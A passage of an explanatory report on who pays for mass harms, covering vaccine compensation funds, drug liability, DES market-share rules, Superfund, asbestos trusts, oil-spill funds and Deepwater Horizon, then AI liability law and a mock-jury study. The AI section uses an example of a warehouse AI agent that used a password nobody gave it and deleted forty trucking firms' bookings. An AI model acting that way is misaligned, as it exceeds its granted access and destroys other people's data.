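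Engstrom traces much of the delay to the table. Before 1995, about 74% of claims involved an injury on the table, and the special masters handled those quickly. HHS then removed the most commonly claimed injuries, citing new science. From 2009 to the time Engstrom wrote, only about 2% of claims involved a listed injury, so nearly everyone had to argue causation. Results also varied by special master. In a 1999 study of 786 claims, their success rates ranged from 33% to 66%, although the court usually assigned cases at random.

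Dorit Reiss, another law professor, replied in *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (2015). Engstrom concedes that she can rarely show that the program does worse than ordinary courts on similar claims. Claimants cause many of the delays themselves while they gather medical records. In 2017, HHS added two common injuries to the table, shoulder damage from badly placed injections and Guillain-Barré after a flu shot, which probably helps explain why so many claims now succeed. No-fault rules seem to work well when the cause is easy to establish. They remove the argument over carelessness, but that was seldom the hardest part of a vaccine case.

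### A harsher program for COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a 2005 law meant for emergencies. People can sue the manufacturers only for "willful misconduct" (Carrier Management, 2020) and must otherwise apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Senator Edward Kennedy called the law a "Christmas present to the drug industry". By June 2026 people had filed 14,760 claims, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Officials had decided 8,004 and found 149 (1.9%) eligible, and only 90 people had received money.

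| | Routine vaccines | Emergency products, including COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Money voted by Congress |
| Time limit for claims | Usually three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to federal courts | HHS officials, with no appeal to a court |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
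| Claimant's lawyer | Paid by the fund | Not paid by the program |
| Claims found eligible, of those decided | 13,310 of 26,670 | 149 of 8,004 |

Success rates differ partly because lawyers screen petitions about routine vaccines, whereas most people apply to the countermeasures program without a lawyer, and many send no medical records or blame the vaccine for illnesses it isn't known to cause. But the program was strict before the pandemic too. It had paid 29 of 499 claims by late 2020, mostly over the 2009 swine flu vaccine. The payments are also modest. At an earlier count in ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*, 51 people had received nearly $6.5 million, an average of about $127,000 each.

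Both programs start by protecting the manufacturer, but people with the same injury can fare very differently under them. How well a fund replaces lawsuits therefore depends on its deadline for claims, its standard of proof and who pays for a lawyer.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary, promised in July 2025 to fix the routine program. In September he suggested he could add symptoms associated with autism to the table. In January 2026 he removed four members of the commission that advises on it, according to *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table* (2026), an article from The Defender, that group's news site. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (2026) reports that in October he opened a clinic to study people who report health problems after vaccination.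 At the time, the table listed 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine.

In July 2026, HHS announced a plan to list injuries that the government would presume COVID-19 vaccines and treatments had caused, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. The department missed its own November 30 target for the proposal, according to The Defender's *HHS Misses November Target for COVID Vaccine Injury Table Proposal* (2026).

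Whoever controls the table has great power over the fund. HHS made most claims harder to win in the 1990s by removing injuries from the table, and a secretary could endanger the fund by adding injuries that vaccines don't cause. If 10,000 claimants won $1 million each for autism, the fund would owe $10 billion, about twice what it has awarded since 1988.

### Brand-name and generic medicines

Ordinary medicines have no such fund, so an injured patient has to sue. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000 and was injected with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and she lost her right hand and forearm. The FDA had approved a label that warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. A jury awarded her about $7 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict because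 FDA rules let a brand-name company strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. Such a company escapes liability only if it can show that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court reached the opposite result for generics. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years and developed a severe movement disorder. Federal law requires a generic's label to match the brand's, so the manufacturers could not have strengthened the warning on their own. The Court therefore held, by five votes to four, that the women couldn't sue over the warning. The majority accepted that the women could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug. In 2013 the Court also barred most claims over a generic's design.

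About nine in ten American prescriptions are now for generics, and the brand-name company often stops selling a drug once copies arrive. There may then be no company that can both change the label and be sued over it. Courts in California and Massachusetts have let some patients sue the brand-name company over a generic it did not make, but most states have refused. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic companies update their own labels, which would have exposed them to lawsuits again. It withdrew the plan in 2018 after the industry warned of higher prices.

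There is little direct evidence on whether warnings got worse. New dangers do appear late in a drug's life. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 53 drugs that, over about five years, acquired the FDA's most serious type of warning after generics had entered the market. The FDA has been able to order label changes since 2007, so patients don't depend on manufacturers alone. But it didn't require its most serious type of warning about gangrene for Phenergan until six months after the Supreme Court decided Levine's lawsuit, nine years after her injury.

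The effect on supply is easier to judge. Makers of generics still faced these suits before 2011, and generics were already taking over the market, so they did not need immunity to grow. Shortages of generics have continued since, and the FDA attributes them mainly to low prices and factory problems. But liability has driven a useful medicine off the market. In 1983 Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, after hundreds of lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. The company won most of the cases that reached a verdict, but its insurance reportedly cost $10 million a year on sales of about $20 million. Large studies found no link between the drug and birth defects, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

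Bendectin and DTP were both cheap, widely used, and easy to blame for misfortunes that are common anyway. Liability is most likely to drive a good product off the market under those conditions, because the number of lawsuits depends more on how many people use it than on how much harm it does.

### When nobody can tell whose product did it

From the 1940s to 1971, doctors gave pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer years later. Perhaps 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and few families could tell which one had made the mother's pills. Under the usual more-likely-than-not test, a daughter who could not identify the maker would lose against every company.

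In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Suppose a daughter's loss is $1 million, and she sues three companies that together had 70% of the market. The other makers have closed or cannot be found.

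| Who bears the $1 million | Each maker pays only its market share | Makers in court cover the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A (40% of sales) | $400,000 | $571,000 |
| Maker B (20%) | $200,000 | $286,000 |
| Maker C (10%) | $100,000 | $143,000 |
| The daughter | $300,000 | nothing |

California chose the first version in 1988. It is a form of several liability in which each maker's share of the damages depends on its sales rather than its fault. Errors in individual cases cancel out over many cases. If 1,000 daughters each lost $1 million, Maker A probably caused about 400 of the injuries, and it pays $400 million. That is about what it would have paid if every pill could be traced to its maker, so its incentive to test the drug is about right.

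The calculation works because every DES pill was equally dangerous. If Maker C's pills had been five times as harmful as the others, Maker C would still have paid only 10%, and its careful competitors would have covered much of the difference. Courts have mostly refused to apply the rule to products that vary. New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it to DTP in 1989, partly because the federal fund already offered those children another way to get compensation. AI models also vary widely, though records of which model a customer used may often make the rule unnecessary.

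### Germany's capped liability and its pool

Germany rewrote its drug law after thalidomide, a sedative that injured thousands of children there before birth. Since 1978 the company that markets a drug has been strictly liable if the drug, properly used, does more harm than medical science considers acceptable, or if its labeling was inadequate. The company now owes at most €600,000 for each person, or an equivalent pension, and €120 million for all the injuries one drug causes. It must have insurance or a bank guarantee for that amount. Because a single insurer might be unwilling to cover €120 million, the company's insurer covers a first layer, and a pool of insurers and reinsurers shares the rest.

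Insurers had refused to cover the American swine flu program because they could see no limit to the claims. The German cap sets a limit, but it leaves victims of a large disaster with less compensation. If a drug caused 1,000 people €600,000 of harm each, they would share €120 million, or €120,000 each. They could seek more only by proving negligence. For comparison, Wyeth set aside more than $21 billion for American claims over fen-phen, a combination of diet drugs that damaged patients' heart valves.

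Germany's arrangement worked poorly in its most serious case, when contaminated clotting products infected well over a thousand Germans with HIV in the 1980s. Many victims could not show which company's batch was responsible, and early settlements were small. In 1995 the government set up a separate fund of DM 250 million. Drug companies paid a little over a third, and public bodies and blood services paid the rest. In 2002 Germany also made causation easier to prove. Courts now presume that a drug caused the injury if it could have done so in the patient's circumstances, unless something else could equally have been the cause.

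## What happens when many polluters share one bill?

Courts could divide the DES bill by market share because every maker's pills were the same. The bill for cleaning up a waste dump is harder to divide, because one dump may hold solvents, paint and sludge from hundreds of firms. Many of those firms are long gone, and few kept good records of what they sent. After Americans learned that a neighborhood called Love Canal stood on an old chemical landfill, Congress passed a law in 1980 to make such firms pay for cleanup. People call the law Superfund, after the trust fund it created.

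### Superfund

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a polluted site and bill the firms responsible, or order them to do the work. Those firms include the site's owners and operators, the companies whose waste ended up there, and some of the haulers who took it there. Liability is strict and retroactive, so a company that dumped waste legally in 1955 can owe money today. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld EPA's decision to extend this liability to two "forever chemicals", according to Borst (2026), in *DC Circuit upholds EPA 'forever chemicals' Superfund rule*.

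Liability is usually also joint and several, so EPA can pursue a few rich firms for the whole cost and leave them to sue the others for contribution. There may be many others to sue. RAND's *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability* estimates that about 127,000 firms are involved at Superfund sites.

EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports that the law has produced $44.2 billion in promised cleanup work and $8.3 billion in repaid government costs since 1980. It is hard to credit the law's retroactive part with preventing pollution, since nobody in 1955 could respond to a law passed in 1980. Liability for future dumping would have been enough to encourage more careful disposal.

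Critics complained that the money was going to lawyers. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, tried to measure this. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) examined the spending of four insurers and five industrial firms with yearly revenues above $20 billion each. It separated cleanup costs from transaction costs, meaning money spent on disputes over who should pay. A follow-up, *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, 1993), surveyed 108 smaller firms.

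| Who spent the money | Years | Share spent on transaction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Four insurers | 1986–1989 | 88% |
| Five very large firms, at 49 sites | 1984–1989 | 19% |
| All private firms at 18 sites (estimate) | 1981–1991 | 32% |

The insurers' figure is high partly because they denied that ordinary liability policies covered old dumps. It also includes open claims, where an insurer may have paid its lawyers but not yet its customer. The share was 69% on closed claims. The estimate for the 18 sites is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 20% to 44%.

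Small contributors fared worst. Firms with revenues under $100 million spent 60% of their money on transaction costs, compared with 15% to 19% for the larger firms in the survey. Dixon and colleagues found that the difference depended on a firm's share of the waste, because part of the legal bill is the same for everyone. If each firm pays a lawyer $60,000, a firm with a $40,000 share of the cleanup spends 60% of its money on the dispute, while a firm with a $1 million share spends less than 6%.

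These early figures probably overstate transaction costs as a share of spending over a site's whole life, because most of the arguing comes before the cleanup. At the 18 sites, transaction costs made up 51% of spending before the first full study of the site but only 20% once cleanup had begun. Dixon (1994) estimated in *Fixing Superfund* that transaction costs made up 36% of the $11.3 billion that firms and insurers together had spent through 1991. He expected the final share to be between 23% and 31%.

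GAO's *Superfund* (2009) found that the number of new lawsuits each year fell by almost half between 1994 and 2007. EPA had started settling earlier, especially with firms that had contributed little waste, and courts had answered many of the open legal questions. There were also fewer sites left to sue over. Cases that reached court with a settlement already agreed took about three months, compared with nearly 16 months for other cases. Nobody has comprehensive data on what the litigation cost.

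A firm can escape joint liability if it shows a reasonable way to divide the harm. The US Supreme Court accepted a very simple method in 2009. A chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had leased part of its land from two railroads. The railroads' parcel made up 19% of the site, the lease covered 45% of the distributor's years in business, and the chemicals spilled on the parcel accounted for two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied the three numbers to get about 6%, raised the result by half to allow for error, and held the railroads liable for 9% of the cleanup cost. The distributor was insolvent and the Court cleared its supplier, Shell, so the federal and state governments had to bear most of the cost.

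Some sites still take decades. EPA put New Jersey's lower Passaic River on its list of the worst sites in 1984 and has identified more than 100 possible polluters, according to Warren (2026), in *Cleanup of NJ's Passaic River inches forward with $125M settlement*. The worst was a factory that made Agent Orange, whose owner later became part of Occidental. A 2020 report commissioned by EPA estimated Occidental's share at between 92.9% and 99.9%. Another 82 parties agreed to pay $150 million, about 8% of the estimated $1.8 billion cost. That is slightly more than 7.1%, the report's highest figure for everyone else. They were paying to end the dispute, but Occidental's former chemical company and Nokia asked an appeals court to throw out the deal, as Rodriguez (2025) reported in *OxyChem, Nokia Tell 3rd Circ. Passaic Cleanup Deal Is Unfair*.

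In September 2026 an Occidental subsidiary agreed to spend $125 million on plants to treat the sediment. Dredging could start in 2030, but Warren notes that nobody has settled who will pay for it. Sharing went more smoothly in Seattle, where dozens of companies, cities and counties agreed without a lawsuit to divide the cost of cleaning up a waterway, according to Mealey's *Responsible Parties To Pay $668M For Superfund Site Cleanup In Consent Decree* (2026), though EPA had put the site on its Superfund list in 2001.

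### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fireproof mineral that American industry used heavily until the 1970s. Its fibers can cause lung disease and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, but symptoms typically take about 40 years to appear. By then, a shipyard worker may have handled products from a dozen companies, and the managers who decided not to warn him have usually retired.

Carroll, Hensler and colleagues pieced together the cost of asbestos litigation from defendants' and insurers' records, which were often confidential (*Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, 2005). By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 companies. Those companies and their insurers had spent $70 billion. Claimants kept 42 cents of each dollar, defense costs took 31 cents, and claimants' lawyers and related expenses took 27 cents.

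So asbestos litigation cost $1.38 for each dollar it put in a claimant's hands. Ordinary injury suits also cost about as much as victims receive, or more, so the large number of defendants can explain only part of this high cost. The difference between asbestos suits and an administrative fund is much larger. Claimants' lawyers and related costs came to 64 cents for every dollar an asbestos claimant kept, while the federal vaccine program has paid lawyers 13 cents per dollar of compensation.

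The defendants in asbestos cases kept changing as companies went bankrupt. Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and left a trust to pay its victims. The trust soon ran short of money and was paying only 10% of each claim's value by 1995, which it cut to 5% in 2001. Congress had meanwhile written this kind of trust into bankruptcy law, and at least 73 companies facing many asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. TCJL, a Texas civil justice group, cites RAND's finding that the 26 largest trusts paid $10.9 billion on 2.4 million claims through 2008. That is about $4,500 per claim, though one person can claim from several trusts. The median trust paid 25% of a claim's value.

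As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, claimants' lawyers looked for companies that could still pay, which Mealey's Litigation Report: Asbestos (2020) calls a search for a "solvent bystander". According to the report, claimants' lawsuits named more than 10,000 entities in 2019. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can weaken deterrence, because executives have no reason to behave differently if they think a lawsuit has little to do with how their company behaved.

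Defenders of joint liability reply that many victims would have gone unpaid without it. Suppose a worker loses $1 million, and four companies are equally to blame. Three are bankrupt, and their trusts pay 25% of what those companies owed.

| Who bears the $1 million | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Three trusts | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| The solvent company | $250,000 | $812,500 |
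| The worker | $562,500 | nothing |

Both sides have a point, because the solvent company pays more than three times its share, but the only alternative in the table leaves the worker with most of the loss. Mondaq's *The Effrontery of the Asbestos Trust Transparency Legislation Efforts*, written from the claimants' side, stresses that several companies are almost always at fault and that the trusts can pay only a small part of their shares.

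The solvent company's bill also depends on whether the worker names the bankrupt ones. The Washington Examiner reported that Lloyd Dixon and Geoffrey McGovern of RAND found that claimants named a company as a source of exposure much less often once it had been bankrupt for two years. If the worker names only the solvent company, it may pay the full $1 million, and the worker can then claim from the trusts as well. Inselbuch and Sackett (2015), in *A Critique Of RAND's Three Reports On Asbestos Trusts And Asbestos Litigation*, object that asbestos defendants and their insurers paid for most of this research. Workers have an incentive to leave out bankrupt companies whoever funded the study, but the funding is a reason for caution about the size of the effect.

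Negotiators twice tried to replace the asbestos lawsuits with a general settlement that would also have covered future victims. The Supreme Court rejected both deals, in 1997 and 1999, and Congress never passed any of the bills for a national fund. One obstacle was the difficulty of predicting how many people would fall ill, which was necessary to fix each company's contribution in advance. Published estimates of asbestos cancer deaths between 1985 and 2009 ranged from about 40,000 to 229,000.

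### Oil tankers

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tons of crude oil. Governments responded with two treaties, which they revised in 1992. Victims of a tanker spill first claim from the shipowner, who is strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's size and must carry insurance for that amount. If that doesn't cover the damage, an international fund pays more. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil a year by sea finance the fund in proportion to the tonnage they receive. Some countries, including Japan and most of western Europe, also belong to a supplementary fund.

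The shipowner's limit rises from 4.51 million special drawing rights for the smallest tankers to 89.77 million for the largest. The first fund brings the total to 203 million (about $270 million), and the supplementary fund brings it to 750 million ($1 billion). Suppose a tanker of 40,000 gross tons causes $600 million of damage.

| Who pays | Country in both funds | Country in the first fund only |
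|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and its insurer | $35 million | $35 million |
| First fund | $235 million | $235 million |
| Supplementary fund | $330 million | nothing |
| Victims | nothing | $330 million |

Shipowners have also voluntarily agreed to reimburse half of what the supplementary fund pays, but as of 2025 that fund had never paid anything. The older funds had dealt with roughly 150 spills since 1978 and paid out about £750 million.

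The scheme has generally worked well for small and medium spills. After the *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, the fund and the ship's insurer paid about €130 million on some 6,000 claims. The fund could not know at first whether claims would exceed its limit, so it began by paying half of each accepted claim and did not pay in full until 2003. The French government and the oil company Total helped by agreeing to be paid last for their own losses.

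When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the limit was far too low to cover the damage. Only €171.5 million was available, and the fund initially paid 15% of accepted losses. Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.6 billion, nine times the limit, and Spain has spent years trying to collect from the ship's insurer. Governments created the supplementary fund in 2003, too late to compensate the *Prestige*'s victims.

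Critics object most to the treaties' channeling rule, which bars victims from suing the charterer, the company that hires the ship, unless it caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. But a charterer can choose between a sound ship and a cheap old one. Total had chartered the *Erika*, which was 24 years old and badly corroded. Total would have paid into the fund anyway as a receiver of oil, but that contribution depends on how much oil a company receives, whatever ships it hires.

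In 2008 a French court convicted Total of causing pollution because it had been careless in inspecting the ship. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the conviction but ruled that the treaty protected Total from paying damages. France's highest court reversed that part in September 2012, finding that Total had been reckless. Getting around the channeling rule had taken nearly thirteen years, and victims would have waited that long for any money if the shipowner and the fund had not paid first.

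Tanker spills of more than seven tons fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to about six a year in the 2010s, even though tankers carried more oil. Governments also required double hulls and inspected ships in port during this period. The timing of the decline fits those measures better than liability limits that hardly affected charterers and receivers.

### One responsible party for American spills

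The United States never joined these funds. In 1990, a year after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which makes a "responsible party" strictly liable for each spill. For a ship this is the owner or operator, and for an offshore well it is the company that leases the seabed. The responsible party must advertise for claims, and can later seek a contribution from anyone else at fault. If it does not settle a claim within 90 days, the claimant can sue or turn to a federal trust fund, which pays the claim and then seeks the money from the responsible party. A tax on oil, 8 cents a barrel in 2010, has supplied much of the fund's money.

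In 2010 the operator of an offshore well owed the whole cost of cleanup but at most $75 million for other damage, such as lost fishing income. The trust fund could pay up to $1 billion per spill. If a spill had caused $2 billion of such damage, the operator and the fund together could have paid $1.075 billion, leaving victims $925 million short. The government raised the operator's cap to about $168 million in 2023.

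The cap does not apply if the operator or one of its contractors caused the spill through gross negligence or by breaking a federal safety rule. States can also impose unlimited liability of their own. An injured fisherman may not know for years whether the cap applies.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Oil flowed for 87 days. BP was the main leaseholder, with two partners. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton had pumped the cement that was supposed to seal the well. The companies blamed one another for the disaster.

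| Time since the explosion | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 months | BP agrees to put $20 billion into a trust for claims and other costs |
| 4 months | An independent claims office opens |
| 6 months | BP formally waives the $75 million cap |
| 21 months | A judge rules on the contracts' indemnities |
| 22 months | BP and lawyers for businesses and residents agree on a settlement |
| 4 years, 4 months | The judge divides the fault |
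| Almost 6 years | He approves BP's settlement with the federal government and five states |

The claims office, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses in a year and a half. People who took a final payment gave up the right to sue BP and its contractors. But claimants received money years before anyone knew each company's share, and the total was almost six times what the cap and the federal fund together would have provided.

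The 2012 settlement replaced this office with a program that had no overall limit for most business losses. Businesses in many areas could prove that the spill had hurt them just by showing that their income had fallen and then recovered in a set pattern. This simple test of causation made claims easier to prove, but it also made the total cost much harder to budget for. BP later complained that it was paying firms the oil had never harmed, but the courts enforced the settlement. BP had expected to pay $7.8 billion and ended up paying more than $10 billion.

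The companies had divided the risk before they started drilling. Transocean had agreed to pay for pollution from the rig at the surface, and BP had agreed to pay for oil from the well, even if Transocean was careless. BP had given Halliburton a similar indemnity. In January 2012 Judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP must honor both indemnities for compensation owed to outsiders, even if the contractors had been grossly negligent, although Halliburton would lose its protection if it had committed fraud. The indemnities did not cover punitive damages, and Transocean's did not cover civil penalties.

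In September 2014, Judge Barbier assigned 67% of the fault for the Deepwater Horizon spill to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP grossly negligent and the other two negligent. If the oil from the well had caused $10 billion of damage, Transocean's share would have been $3 billion, but BP had already promised to pay it. Four years of litigation over blame therefore barely changed who compensated the victims.

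The finding of gross negligence mattered far more for the government's penalties. It raised the maximum fine from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel, or from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion for the 3.19 million barrels that Barbier found had reached the Gulf. BP settled these penalties for $5.5 billion, as part of a deal worth about $20.8 billion. Transocean paid $1.4 billion in criminal and civil penalties, none of which it could pass on to BP. It paid claimants only about $212 million, so penalties probably gave rig owners more reason to be careful than liability to the public did.

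People who fell ill had less success claiming compensation than people who lost income. Several thousand cleanup workers and residents sued BP over illnesses they blamed on the oil or the chemicals used to disperse it. Courts dismissed most of those cases, usually because the claimants could not prove what had caused their illness.

The spill cost BP more than $65 billion. BP could pay because it was one of the largest companies in the world, and it had strong reasons to pay quickly because an angry American government controlled where it could drill next. A small operator that drilled the same well would have owed the same cleanup bill and probably gone bankrupt within months. The only money left to cover the bill would have been the trust fund's $1 billion and whatever the operator's partners and contractors could be made to pay.

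## Who pays for harm done by AI under current law and pending bills?

No country has set up a fund or an industry pool for AI accidents, so the forty trucking firms whose bookings the warehouse agent deleted would have to rely on general liability law. People disagree about how much that law would help them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. But Weil, the law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), is more confident that existing rules apply to the companies involved.

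### The truckers in an American court

The leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the warehouse could not easily deny responsibility for what its agent did. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer to a customer. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another company was more at fault.

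The truckers would probably have to sue for negligence rather than under the federal hacking law. The agent did use a password nobody had given it, and the truckers' average loss of $250,000 is well above the $5,000 minimum for suing under that law. But they would also have to prove that somebody intentionally broke into the booking platform, and nobody at the developer, the deployer or the warehouse intended that.

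Under product liability, people harmed by AI would not have to argue about how careful the developer was, but only if an AI model is a product. American courts have usually counted only physical goods as products. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that a risk-scoring formula New Jersey judges used in bail decisions was not a product. The mother who sued had blamed the formula for the release of a man accused of killing her son.

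The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google, which she said had supplied a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no appeals court will review the ruling, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

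Families have since sued OpenAI on similar grounds. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, accuse the company of negligence and defective design. OpenAI has answered that he misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. If a jury partly agreed, it could reduce the family's award under comparative negligence rules. The user's share of fault may therefore matter as much as what counts as a product.

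Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that an outside party has approved. Such an injunction would change how OpenAI operates but would not compensate anyone.

### A jury splits the blame for a crash

An American jury has divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle.

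In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its share, about $42.6 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have demanded the full $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's earlier settlement with them.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total Tesla was ordered to pay. A company can therefore face a very large judgment even when it bears less than half the fault. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal.

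The state's liability rule can affect the result as much as the jury does. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, though not for pain and suffering. If the warehouse case produced the 30/50/20 split described earlier and the deployer still had only $1 million, the truckers would be unable to recover $4 million of their losses in Florida, but in California they could collect it from the developer.

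### How jurors treat the machine

The warehouse jurors would have to divide the fault without assigning any to the agent, as mock jurors did in the second round of an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. The experiment's cases were a kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice, a diet plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. Each of the 199 participants, working alone, judged two of these cases.

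Jurors assigned fault to the AI system in 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% of those on the deleted files, but in only 16% on the scam and 10% on the diet plan. The researchers had written the cases so that the deployer helped cause the harm in the first two but not in the other two.

Three jurors divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way in the first round, but then reacted very differently when they learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault.

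| Party | First round, all three jurors | Juror 1, revised | Juror 2, revised | Juror 3, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Deployer | 40% | 55% | 47% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – | – |

Juror 1 gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer. Juror 2 increased everyone's share proportionally. Juror 3 increased the victim's and user's shares and reduced the deployer's. On a $100,000 loss, Juror 3's revision would have cost the victim $15,000 more than Juror 1's. Nguyen and colleagues' estimates of shifted blame range from 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. The low estimate counts only jurors like Juror 3, while the high estimate also counts jurors like Juror 2.

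The experiment also tested whether jurors adjust their fault percentages to get a victim paid. In some states a victim with half the fault recovers nothing, so a sympathetic juror might write 49% instead of 50%. In a final round, some jurors learned about a threshold of this kind, while others learned only about rules with no threshold. An on-screen calculator showed all of them how their percentages would affect the payout.

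Jurors who knew about a threshold moved across it in only 10 of 258 verdicts, and nine of those changes helped the victim. Jurors who didn't know about one crossed the same thresholds in 3 of 131 verdicts. Together, the four threshold rules raised the chance of a verdict on the victim's side by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none had a statistically significant effect by itself.

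Jurors who did move a share across the threshold sometimes gave new reasons. One raised a deployer's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole loss, after assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the case description included no such promise. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Nguyen and colleagues found no juror who cited the rule or its effect on the payout.

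This is mildly reassuring about threshold rules, but the estimates are imprecise. The data are compatible with an effect of up to 15 percentage points for the rule that makes a defendant with at least 51% of the fault pay everything. The participants all had university degrees and decided alone, while real jurors hear lawyers argue and then deliberate together.

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception that would make companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon already have a similar exception for toxic spills. The proposed exception would protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay. It would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim alone, as they did in 23 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. The experiment did not include a separate developer because the researchers expect developers and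 deployers to settle their shares by contract.

The deleted-files case is the closest to the warehouse incident. On average, the jurors put 41% of the fault on the victim, who ran the shared server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. The truckers had much less control over the booking platform, but those without copies of their bookings could still lose part of their award.

### What the contracts do

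After a verdict, a contract can still shift the cost to another party. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says developers routinely push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

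The truckers never signed these contracts, so they can still sue the developer. Suppose the deployer were worth $100 million and had agreed to indemnify the developer. After a 30/50/20 verdict, the deployer would pay its own $5 million and reimburse the developer's $3 million, so the developer would end up paying nothing. The warehouse would pay $2 million.

If the deployer has only $1 million, the indemnity can reduce what the truckers collect from the deployer. In a several-liability state, the deployer owes the truckers $5 million and, under the indemnity, would also owe the developer $3 million. If a bankruptcy court divided the $1 million in proportion to the two debts, the truckers would get $625,000 instead of $1 million.

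There is a reasonable case for letting companies make these deals. The deployer decides which passwords an agent can access and whether a person must approve deletions, and it can charge customers for the risk it accepts. BP's indemnities after Deepwater Horizon also did victims little harm, because BP could honor them. But an AI developer's customer may be far smaller than the developer and know much less about how the model fails. An indemnity from such a customer weakens the developer's reason to fix the model without giving anyone else the ability to do so.

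### How the bills would divide the loss

American lawmakers have proposed very different ways to divide fault between developers and deployers. A new Colorado law is the only American measure in the table that has passed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When a developer is liable | How the loss is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Its system contributes to unlawful discrimination | By relative fault |
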